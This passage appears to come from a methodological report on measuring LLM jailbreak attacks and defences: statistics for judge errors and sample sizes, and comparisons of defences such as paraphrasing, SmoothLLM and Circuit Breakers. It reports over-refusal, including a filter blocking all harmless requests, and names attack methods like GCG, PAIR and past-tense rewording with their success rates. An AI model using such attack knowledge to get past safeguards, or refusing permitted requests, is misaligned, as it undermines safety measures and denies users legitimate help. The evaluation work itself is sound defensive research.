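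About 94% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where each checked response represents eight, compared with two in the flagged group. Checking 40 flagged and 160 unflagged responses, in proportion to group size, would reduce the margin from 4.6 points to about 4.0 with no extra labels. Drawing 200 responses at random without using the judge would give a margin of about 5.3 points.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with proportional sampling, which they compared with more elaborate methods on four sets of human judgements. After they had divided the items into ten groups by automatic score, also using the scores to adjust the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main tests. Unequal allocation sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when it assigned too few human checks to groups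 where the scores indicated high confidence but human verdicts varied. For jailbreaks, this is a reason to keep checking responses that the judge labels as refusals with high confidence.

The variance formula gives a group zero uncertainty when people find no successes in it, even though the group may still contain some. Suppose a judge flags only 10 of 1,000 responses from a well-defended system, and people find no successes in a sample of 100 from the other 990. If 3% of the unflagged responses were successes, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The judge would then have missed about 30 successes, three times the number of responses it flagged.

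All these figures are shares of responses. To check a best-of-k rate, the evaluator has to sample goals instead. One real success is enough to confirm that the attacker achieved a goal, but to confirm a failure the evaluator has to read every response for that goal. With 100 attempts per goal, checking 20 apparent failures means reading 2,000 responses.

### Reusing labels from another test

Each system needs its own labelled sample, even though labelling is expensive, because the 80% and 10% in the example depend on how common successes are. The judge in the example finds two-thirds of real successes and wrongly flags 5.3% of failures. Against a defended system with a true success rate of 5%, it would flag 8.3% of responses. Applying the old 80% and 10% to the flagged and unflagged responses would give an estimated success rate of 16%. The defence would then seem to have removed a third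 of the successes, when it had removed about four-fifths.

The judge's error rates can carry over if the judge behaves the same way on both systems. Solving the formula for the expected success rate gives

true rate = (raw rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which yields the correct 5% here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval for this estimate that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates.

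However, a judge's error rates often change from one model to another, and dividing by a small TPR − FPR magnifies the error from assuming they stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with exam questions. On biology, the difference between one judge's true and false positive rates was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Reusing one set of labels for both models can put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that makes the ranking look conclusive. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, which gives up much of the saving in hand labelling.

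Even with the right error rates, correcting the judge's results may be a poor use of human time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The corrected estimate was never more precise than one made directly from the same number of human labels. Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison on exam questions and found that correction reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, even under favourable assumptions. Neither study used jailbreaks, but both suggest that someone comparing defences should label fresh responses from each system and use the judge only to sort them.

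### The limits of human labels

Hand-checking is slow. Giving each of 200 responses two labels takes more than 13 hours at two minutes per label. Checking the invented evaluation, with three attacks on three systems, the same way would take 120 hours. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that an automated judge saves the most work when it predicts human ratings well for a large part of the material and poorly for the rest, because people can then concentrate on the rest. Jailbreak responses often fit this pattern, because most are plain refusals.

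Checking by hand also exposes people to material that may distress them. Gao's annotators took part voluntarily, knew beforehand what they would read, and could stop at any time. Gao published totals but not the individual labels, partly to avoid redistributing harmful text, so outsiders can't check particular decisions. Giving other researchers controlled access would be one compromise.

Most annotators can tell whether a response attempts a forbidden task, but not whether dangerous instructions would work. Specialists can judge more, but only in their own fields. The doctoral students who labelled conversations for Rahman and colleagues were well qualified to assess malware, but the benchmarks also cover harassment and misinformation. Expert graders cost more, and even they may be unable to tell whether a procedure works without trying it, which would be dangerous and often illegal.

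Harmless substitutes, such as the mathematics questions that Nikolić and colleagues used, avoid that problem. They measure how much an attack damages a model's answers in general, but not whether a particular set of dangerous instructions is correct. Evaluators can also choose a criterion their annotators can apply, such as whether the model tried to help, and report the result as a compliance rate.

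Annotators can make the same mistakes as automated judges. In two of the five disagreements in Gao's audit, a polite refusal at the start of the response had misled the dissenting annotator. A second label exposed the mistake in both cases, but if the refusal had misled both annotators, they would have agreed and nobody would have reviewed the response. Evaluators can guard against this by telling annotators to read to the end and by planting test items in which harmful content follows a refusal.

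Such mistakes matter most among the unflagged responses. If two of the ten successes that people found among those responses were labelling errors, the corrected rate in the example would fall from 24% to 22.4%. Two errors among the flagged responses would change it by only 0.4 percentage points. If there is time to get a third opinion on only a few responses, it is therefore best to choose the apparent successes that the judge missed.

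## Fixed sample sizes and what they can resolve

Even if every verdict is right, a success rate depends on which goals the test happens to include. A defence that fails on 12 of 100 goals might fail on 7 or 18 of another 100 from the same source. Evaluators still use short, fixed lists of goals because attacks are expensive and results from different lists are hard to compare.

### Why evaluators fix the sample

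In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues estimate the computation needed to attack one request. GCG uses 256,000 forward passes (runs of an input through the model), one per query, and 500 backward passes to compute gradients. PAIR needs up to 60 outputs from the attacking model and 60 from its target. At 500 tokens per output and one forward pass per token, that makes up to 60,000 forward passes, plus the judge's computation. Running GCG on 100 goals against three systems would take about 77 million forward passes.

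A short list of goals saves computation for the researchers who choose it, but it can create more work for everyone else. Unless researchers use a shared list, anyone comparing a new attack with theirs has to rerun the older attacks on the same goals, and may have to retrain the defences too.

Beyer and colleagues cite jailbreak papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. Researchers usually cut down a larger set to save computation, focus on harder requests or remove poor ones. The most common choice in black-box work is still a 50-request subset of AdvBench, according to *For Research Purpose Only* (2026). *Graph of Attacks* (2025) gives three reasons for using this subset: the computation needed to run GCG on more requests, consistency with earlier papers, and the many duplicates in the full set of 520.

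JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took the rest from existing sets. They made sure each goal was distinct and that a model could achieve it by writing text, because earlier sets contained duplicates and impossible tasks.

Image researchers can use far larger samples. RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers. It uses all 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures, and a fixed set of 5,000 from the larger ImageNet (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and saves computation by skipping any image that the classifier already got wrong under an earlier attack (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020).

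### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range that an evaluator calculates from a sample, using a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for a measured rate p̂ on n goals is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 goals. The standard error is 4.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. An attack with a true success rate of 43% could produce this result, and so could one with a true rate of 57%.

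The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many goals. The table gives the margin for the sample sizes above when half the attacks succeed. The last column gives the highest plausible true success rate if none succeed.

| Goals or images | Margin at a 50% success rate | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points | 7.2% |
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 5.8% |
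| 100 | ±9.8 points | 3.0% |
| 159 | ±7.8 points | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 0.03% |

The upper bound comes from asking how high the true rate p could be before a run of failures became implausible. The chance of no successes on 100 goals is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A quick approximation is 3/n. A developer who reports that no attack succeeded on 100 goals therefore can't rule out that the same attack would succeed on 3% of similar goals. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 3.6%.)

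When a sample contains no successes, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, failing in the same way as the variance formula for hand-checked samples. If the true success rate is 2%, about 13% of samples of 100 goals will contain no successes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook confidence interval for language model evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1.

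They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 6 successes on 100 goals, the Wilson interval is 2.8% to 12.5%, while the textbook formula gives 1.3% to 10.7%. The upper end matters most to someone relying on the defence, and the textbook formula puts it too low. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

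### Comparing two defences on the same goals

Suppose an attack succeeds on 12 of 100 goals against Defence C and on 6 of the same 100 against Defence D.

| | D fails | D holds |
|---|---|---|
| C fails | 4 | 8 |
| C holds | 2 | 86 |

On 90 of the goals, both defences had the same outcome, which is no evidence that either is better. The other ten goals split eight to two in favour of D. If the defences were equally good, each of those ten would be as likely to favour C as D, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

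2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11.

This is the p-value of the exact form of McNemar's test. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant, even though D halved the measured success rate. With the same proportions on 200 goals, the split would be 16 to 4 and p would be about 0.01.

At least six goals must have different outcomes under the two defences before the exact test can give a p-value below 0.05. If an attack succeeds on 5 goals against one defence and on none against the other, p is 0.06, whether the evaluation used 50 goals or 5,000.

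Pairing the results by goal helps because some goals are hard to achieve against any system and others are easy. The variance of the difference between two measured rates is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the same goals tend to succeed against both systems. In the example, pairing cuts the standard error of the six-point difference from 4.0 points to 3.1. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 170 goals per defence to get the same precision.

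A paired test needs the result for each goal, which many papers don't publish. With only the totals, 12 successes against C and 6 against D, the p-value could be between 0.03 and 0.24. It is 0.03 if every goal that succeeded against D also succeeded against C, and 0.24 if none did.

Beyer and colleagues' main case study has this limitation. They re-examined a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which reported that OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. By counting pixels in a chart, they estimated that o1 had handled 274 of 313 harmful requests correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 247, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). On 250 harmless requests, the totals were 232 and 222, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.12). They concluded that the public test sets alone couldn't support the claim of improvement on both measures,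 although OpenAI's larger internal sets did.

The test was unpaired, however. If o1 answered every harmless request that Claude answered, plus ten more, a paired test would give p = 0.002. The difference on harmful requests was no longer significant when people labelled the responses, with the two models scoring 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38).

To choose a sample size in advance, an evaluator decides what difference the test should be able to detect. For one attempt per goal on each system, Miller's formula is equivalent to

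n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and v is the variance of the difference on a single goal. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. For Defences C and D, v is about 0.096, so a six-point difference needs roughly 210 goals. Miller's own example, with slightly different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference.

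### Many comparisons in one table

Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, so running many tests makes a false positive more likely. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models in 21 pairs and reports 14 significant differences without correcting for the number of tests. If all seven models were equally robust, about one pair would still appear to differ on average. Most of the 14 differences are therefore probably real, but readers can't tell which ones might be false positives.

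The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) combines this correction with paired tests. With 21 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0024. In an exact paired test, that takes at least ten goals on which the two systems' outcomes differ, all favouring the same system, and a small sample may not contain that many.

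### More attempts do not replace more goals

Chance affects a success rate through the sampling of goals, the attack's search, and the model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the variation between answers.

Let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt at goal i succeeds. If an evaluator makes K independent attempts at each of n goals, the variance of the estimated one-shot rate is

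[Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K] / n.

More attempts shrink only the second term, while more goals shrink both. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, so that every value of pᵢ from 0 to 1 is equally common. Four attempts per goal then halve the variance, but no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it. Ten attempts at each of 100 goals are as informative as single attempts at 250 goals, and unlimited attempts at the same 100 goals are only as informative as single attempts at 300. (This applies to estimates of the one-shot rate. Extra attempts that count towards a best-of-k rate change the quantity being measured.)

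Treating repeated attempts on the same prompt as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. *The Great Pretender* (2026) runs 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculates Wilson intervals for 5,000 observations. Those 5,000 runs would give as much information as about 2,100 independent ones if difficulty varied across prompts as in Miller's example, and only as much as 1,000 if each prompt either always worked or never did.

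Repetition is more useful in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between goals cancels out. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. In an unpaired comparison, two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. It is less certain that attacks show the same pattern, since two defences may fail on quite different goals.

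Drawing ten answers to one finished GCG suffix averages out the randomness in the answers but not in the search that produced the suffix. To measure the randomness from the search, the evaluator has to run the search again. Some attacks use one suffix or one trained attacking model for every goal, so a lucky search or training run raises the success rate on all the goals at once. Adding goals doesn't average out this luck, so the evaluator has to repeat the search or training to see how much the result varies.

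RobustBench accepts only classifiers that always give the same label to the same image, which removes randomness from their answers. Even so, some differences between attacks are too small to interpret. Croce and colleagues note that the two best attacks on one much-tested CIFAR-10 model differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. A paired test could not give a p-value below 0.25 for a gap of three images.

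### Near-duplicate goals

Goals that closely resemble each other tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than a new one. If the goals come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of goals divided by the design effect. For example, 100 goals made by wording each of 20 requests in five ways, with ρ = 0.75, have a design effect of 4, so they give only as precise an estimate as 25 independent goals.

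One large group of similar requests can also reduce the effective sample size. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) found that 24 of about 500 AdvBench requests asked how to make a bomb. If those 24 always succeeded or failed together and the other 476 were independent, the full set would measure the success rate only as precisely as about 240 independent requests. Removing duplicates, as in the 50-request subset, therefore loses less information than the drop in the number of requests suggests.

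In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on samples of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the samples contained ten versions each of ten templates. With the repeated templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.03, so an evaluator has to measure ρ rather than assume it.

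Clustered standard errors correct for groups by using the correlations observed within them. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. They work poorly when there are only a few groups, because the sample then contains little information about how groups differ. For one-shot scores, Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from earlier tests and widening the interval accordingly. The widened intervals were still too narrow for a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts works, so intervals for best-of-k rates may also be too narrow.

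### What a larger sample cannot repair

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from drawing goals at random from a larger population. Jailbreak benchmark developers write or select their goals by hand, so that population is partly hypothetical. Chouldechova and colleagues also stress that intervals and significance tests do not account for bias in what is being measured.

Undocumented subsets are one source of bias. Two papers that report results on "50 AdvBench requests" may have used different requests. If one group kept the hardest requests and the other dropped them, their rates will differ even if both calculated their intervals carefully. Beyer and colleagues found that researchers often describe their selection poorly or not at all. They suggest using the full set or, where that is impractical, a small subset that the benchmark's developers have fixed in advance.

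A public set also lets developers tune their defences to it, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a defence on the same 100 goals and publishes the best. If all 20 have a true attack success rate of 10% and their results are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 5% on average. Results on shared goals are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Testing the chosen version on new goals would give an estimate without this bias.

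Training can adapt a defence to a benchmark more directly. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here", because the benchmarks supply target answers in that form. R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, is fairly resistant to other attacks that use these targets but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less. Beyer and colleagues also measured how likely 25 models were to begin an answer this way when asked for a harmless blog post about a software library. The opening was extremely improbable for several models with extra safety training, probably because their training data had contained similar phrases. An attack aimed at that phrase could fail on such a model even if the model would comply using different wording.

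The goals may also differ from what real attackers want. *Behind the Mask* (2025) points out that most requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench state their harmful purpose openly. An attacker might instead present the same request as part of an engineering project. Most sets consist of short English requests that a model can answer in one turn. Ten thousand more such requests would give a very precise estimate of how a defence handles blunt English requests, but little information about how it handles long conversations or other languages.

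### When a small sample is enough

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small sets. Attacks on text need so much computation that requiring thousands of goals would exclude many university researchers, and quick experiments let people test more ideas. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to a particular model could reach very high success rates.

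Large effects show up even in small samples. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 50 goals, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is 93%, which is enough to refute a claim that the defence stops nine attacks in ten. With five successes out of five, the lower end would be only 48%. A single verified break refutes a claim that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, whatever the sample size.

Neither argument helps with the comparisons that make up most results tables. On 50 requests to Llama 2, Nguyen and colleagues counted 11 successes for an attack that rewrites requests persuasively and 9 for GCG, using a judge based on StrongREJECT. The Wilson intervals run from 13% to 35% and from 10% to 31%, so the test doesn't show which attack is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues say they have not shown that their differences are statistically significant.

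Evaluators can also test in stages. Timm and colleagues first screen candidate jailbreaks on a few requests, then test the promising ones on a larger sample. They set the size of that sample beforehand, based on the error rates they will accept and the smallest difference they want to detect.

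## Putting several defences against several attacks

Researchers who compare several defences usually report a table like the invented one near the beginning, with a row for each system and a column for each attack. A cell gives the success rate of one attack against one defence:

r(d, a) = Σᵢ v(i, d, a) / n,

where n is the number of goals and v(i, d, a) is 1 if attack a achieved goal i against defence d, and 0 if not. One row belongs to the undefended system.

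A difference between two cells in a column is evidence about the defences only if everything else stayed the same. The evaluator has to use the same target model, goals, attack budget, judge and system settings for both defences, including the system prompt, temperature and reply length. Reply length also affects how often attacks succeed. If the aim is only to rank defences, different attacks can have different budgets, as long as each attack has the same budget against every defence. Ranking the attacks as well requires comparable budgets across the columns.

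Using one judge throughout can still treat attacks and models unequally. Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, to about 5.3 million responses. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied even among four models built on Mistral 7B, two of which had extra training as a defence.

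Cells can also measure different things. In some studies, researchers run the attack afresh against each defended system. In others, they use a static attack, saving the prompts that worked on the undefended model and resending them with the defence in place. The 2024 study by Xu and colleagues appears to use the second method, because the denominators in its defence tables match the numbers of prompts that succeeded without a defence. For example, AutoDAN produced 56 successful prompts against Llama 2, and each defence's cell gives the share of those 56 that still got through.

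Replaying prompts also gives no result for an attack that never worked. One attack had no successes against Llama 2, so its cells are 0 out of 0. Xu and colleagues print them as 0% and include them in the averages, which makes every defence look better. The average share of prompts that got past LLM Guard, an open-source filter, rises from 48.5% to 54.6% when the empty cell is left out.

### From AutoAttack to shared benchmarks for language models

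In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a strict way of combining results from several attacks on image classifiers. Researchers had mostly been testing their own defences with projected gradient descent, which could fail against a weak defence if the step size was badly chosen. AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth is a black-box attack, so it can still work when a defence makes the gradients useless.

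AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four of its attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack later that year and set a fixed limit on how much an attack may change an image for each of its leaderboards.

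Similar standards for language models came in 2024. HarmBench provided common code for 18 attacks in addition to its goals and judge, and its developers ran the attacks on 33 models. JailbreakBench fixed the system prompts as well as the goals and the judge, and collected successful attack prompts for other researchers to reuse. Both report a separate success rate for each attack, so readers must decide how to combine the rates when judging a defence.

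Many researchers still write their own code. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to toolkits that are inflexible, unreliable, hard to learn and not guaranteed to be maintained. They also found that HarmBench's version of GCG, like another widely used one, often fails to exclude special tokens that an ordinary user could not enter. An attack that needs these tokens may succeed in tests but be impossible to carry out through a chat window.

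### How the summary decides the winner

Suppose three attacks each try the same 100 goals against two more invented defences, E and F. Against Defence E, the first attack achieves goals 1 to 20, the second achieves 21 to 40 and the third achieves 41 to 60. Against Defence F, all three attacks achieve goals 1 to 30.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean rate | Union rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
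| Defence E | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Defence F | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The mean rate is the average of the cells in a row. The union rate is the share of goals that at least one attack achieved:

union(d) = Σᵢ maxₐ v(i, d, a) / n.

Defence E does better on the mean rate and Defence F on the union rate, although both rates come from the same results. AutoAttack's robust accuracy is one minus a union rate, if images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack count as attack successes.

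The mean rate applies to an attacker who picks one method without knowing which works best, and the union rate to one who can try every method on every goal. Most real attackers can try a second method when the first fails, so the union rate is usually closer to the risk. However, it accumulates the judge's false positives across attacks, much as a best-of-k rate does across attempts. It also can't fall when an evaluator adds another attack, so two union rates are comparable only if they cover the same attacks.

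Readers can't calculate a union rate from a table of success rates, because they need to know which goals each attack achieved. They can only put limits on it:

maxₐ r(d, a) ≤ union(d) ≤ min(1, Σₐ r(d, a)).

The limits are 20% and 60% for Defence E, and 30% and 90% for Defence F. The true rate is at the upper limit for E and at the lower limit for F. With many attacks, the upper limit is usually 100%, but the lower limit is still useful because it shows the worst cell in the row.

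### What four comparisons found

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 produced large tables comparing jailbreak defences across attacks. The earliest is by Xu and colleagues (2024). *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered by far the most models. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the most defences, all on one model. A 2026 survey by a different group, also Xu and colleagues, tested fewer defences but measured their running costs.

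| Study | Attacks | Defences | Models in the defence tests | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 9 | 7 | Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 |
| Shen and colleagues | 19 | 9 | 49 models | 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | 19 | 29 | Vicuna 7B | 342 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 13 | 5 | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 200 |

In the 2024 study, the best usable defence was Bergeron, which uses a second language model to check for harmful material. Averaged across the attacks, it let through 11% of the previously successful prompts on Llama 2, 17% on GPT-3.5 and 29% on Vicuna. OpenAI's moderation tool let through between 82% and 93%. SmoothLLM came second on Llama 2, and RA-LLM came second on the other two models. Both defences make randomly altered copies of a prompt and check how the model responds to them.

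Those averages give each attack equal weight, regardless of its number of prompts. On Vicuna, Xu and colleagues had 19,909 successful prompts to resend, 13,161 of them from a single collection of jailbreak templates. LLM Guard let through 63% on average across the nine attacks, ranking fourth. But it stopped 88% of the template prompts, so it let through only 33% of all the prompts, ranking second by that measure. Neither average is a union rate, which might rank the defences differently again.

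Shen and colleagues found that paraphrasing, where another model rewords each prompt before it reaches the target model, worked best. Their judge scored responses from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, which helps explain why the rates are low. The table gives the average over all their models and attacks.

| Defence | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 4% |
| Semantic SmoothLLM (several reworded copies of the prompt) | 5% |
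| SelfDefense (the model checks for harm) | 5% |
| GoalPriority (an instruction to put safety before helpfulness) | 6% |
| SelfReminder (a reminder of the safety rules) | 6% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 10% |
| RPO (an optimised addition to the prompt) | 11% |
| Perplexity filter (blocks improbable text) | 12% |
| No defence | 12% |

The individual cells are more informative than the averages. Paraphrasing cut the success rate of a random search for adversarial suffixes from 35% to 5%, while GoalPriority only cut it to 28%. But GoalPriority did better against an attack that puts the request into the past tense, which succeeded 20% of the time without a defence, 15% with paraphrasing and 6% with GoalPriority. This makes sense because a paraphrase can destroy a suffix of strange characters but usually preserves the meaning of an ordinary sentence, including its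 tense. The perplexity filter was similarly specialised. It cut GCG's success rate from 4% to zero but did little against most other attacks.

Chen and colleagues single out RA-LLM and ICD, which adds examples of refusals to the prompt. Averaged across cells, the attack success rate is 13% with RA-LLM and 15% with ICD, compared with 51% for undefended Vicuna. But an attack that combines a template with random search succeeded 52% of the time against RA-LLM, and the past-tense attack succeeded 53% of the time against ICD. RA-LLM ranks first by average but seventh by worst cell. Backdoor Alignment, which trains the model to behave safely when its input contains a secret trigger, has the best worst-cell result, at 43%.

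The past-tense attack had a success rate of at least 35% against all 29 defences, so no defence in the study can have a union rate below 35%. Chen and colleagues describe a "generalization crisis", in which defences fit particular attacks and fail against others. Their example is the perplexity filter, which cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 3%. It did much less against Morpheus, an attacking model that adapts over several turns of conversation. (Their discussion gives 33% for Morpheus with the filter, but their table gives 55%, down from 77%.)

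The studies' results also disagree. The defence that Chen and colleagues call ICD came second of 29 in their tests, while a defence from the same original paper came seventh of nine in tests by Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues ranked paraphrasing and the perplexity filter at opposite ends, but both averaged 27% in the results of Chen and colleagues.

The target model probably explains some of the disagreement, since Vicuna is much easier to jailbreak than most of the 49 models. The helper model may matter too. Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for every defence that needed a helper, and its own safety training may have led it to soften or refuse some of the requests it was supposed to paraphrase. The attacks and judges also differed, so the disagreement can't be traced to one cause. A single table therefore can't easily support a general claim that one defence is better than another.

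### The defence success rate

The 2026 survey ranks defences by the defence success rate (DSR), the share of an attack's original success that the defence removes:

DSR = (undefended ASR − defended ASR) / undefended ASR.

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 10%, the DSR is 75%. The DSR accounts for some attacks being stronger than others, but it doesn't show how often the attack still succeeds. Xu and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers on Llama 3 8B against two attacks. The success rate of an optimising attack that adapts its prompt to the model fell from 97% to 10%, and that of Best-of-N fell from 11% to 1%. The DSR is about 90% for both, yet the first attack still achieves ten times as many goals as the second.

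The DSR is also unstable when an attack rarely works on the undefended model. Best-of-N succeeded there on 22 of 200 goals (11%), so each goal the defence protects raises the DSR by 4.5 percentage points. If an attack never worked on the undefended model, the DSR is undefined.

Averaging several DSRs can also mislead. Suppose a defence cuts one attack's success rate from 90% to 45% and another's from 10% to zero. The DSRs are 50% and 100%, which average 75%, but the attacks' average success rate fell from 50% to 22.5%, a reduction of 55%. The average DSR is higher because it gives the weak attack the same weight as the strong one. Evaluators who report a DSR should therefore give the undefended and defended rates beside it.

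### Harmless tasks and running costs

For each defence in the 2026 survey, the table below gives the average DSR across the survey's 13 separate attacks and the extra resources the defence uses. Hidden State Guard reads the model's internal activations and blocks prompts that look malicious. In this comparison, Llama Guard screens the prompt, and Aligner has another model rewrite the finished answer.

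| Defence | DSR, Mistral | DSR, Llama 3 | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |
| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 0 | 1.4 s |

Hidden State Guard has the highest average on both models. On Llama 3, however, SelfReminder comes within a point of it, needs no extra memory and adds less than half as much delay. Both defences did worst against the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker, but SelfReminder removed 62% of the attack's successes while Hidden State Guard removed 46%. SelfReminder is therefore a reasonable choice for Llama 3, but not for Mistral, where it is the worst of the five defences. Xu and colleagues suggest that SelfReminder depends on the safety training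 the model already has, and Mistral has less.

Circuit Breakers reduced attack success more than Llama Guard did on both models and used less memory and time, so on these measures there is no reason to prefer Llama Guard. Circuit Breakers does need a separate round of training for each model, and it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. Llama Guard's poorer performance weakens the survey's conclusion that prompt filters work best, which rests mainly on the results for Hidden State Guard. On Llama 3, Llama Guard did not reduce the success of two attacks that use a language model to write prompts.

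The survey tests ordinary use mostly with mathematics and logic problems. These look nothing like attacks, so a filter is unlikely to block them. Hidden State Guard barely reduced performance on these problems, but that is weak evidence about whether it would block a nurse's question about overdoses. Beyer and colleagues criticise defence papers in general for reporting such tests of ability without also testing for wrongful refusals.

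The 2024 study shows why the column for harmless requests is essential. Aegis, an open-source filter, stopped every attack prompt on Llama 2 and would have ranked first, but it also blocked all 805 harmless requests. Xu and colleagues therefore left it out of their ranking.

Less extreme rates of blocking harmless requests also change the ranking. On Vicuna, RA-LLM came second and a perplexity filter third, but each blocked 197 of the 805 harmless requests (24%). If a company rules out any defence that blocks more than 15% of harmless requests, both drop out and LLM Guard moves up from fourth to second, behind Bergeron.

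Shen and colleagues counted the tokens each defence used and measured usefulness by how often another model preferred the defended system's answers. Semantic SmoothLLM used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, and SelfDefense made the answers noticeably worse. Shen and colleagues recommend paraphrasing as a practical compromise.

### How implementation moves a cell

Two teams can run an attack with the same name on the same model and get quite different numbers. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in six ways, all of which a careful researcher might have chosen. They judged the prompt at each step of the search and counted a goal as achieved if any prompt worked. The starting set-up uses 16-bit weights, a strict filter on the tokens that the search may use, and Meta's recommended chat template (the fixed text and markers that surround each message).

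| Change to the starting set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a common version of GCG | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

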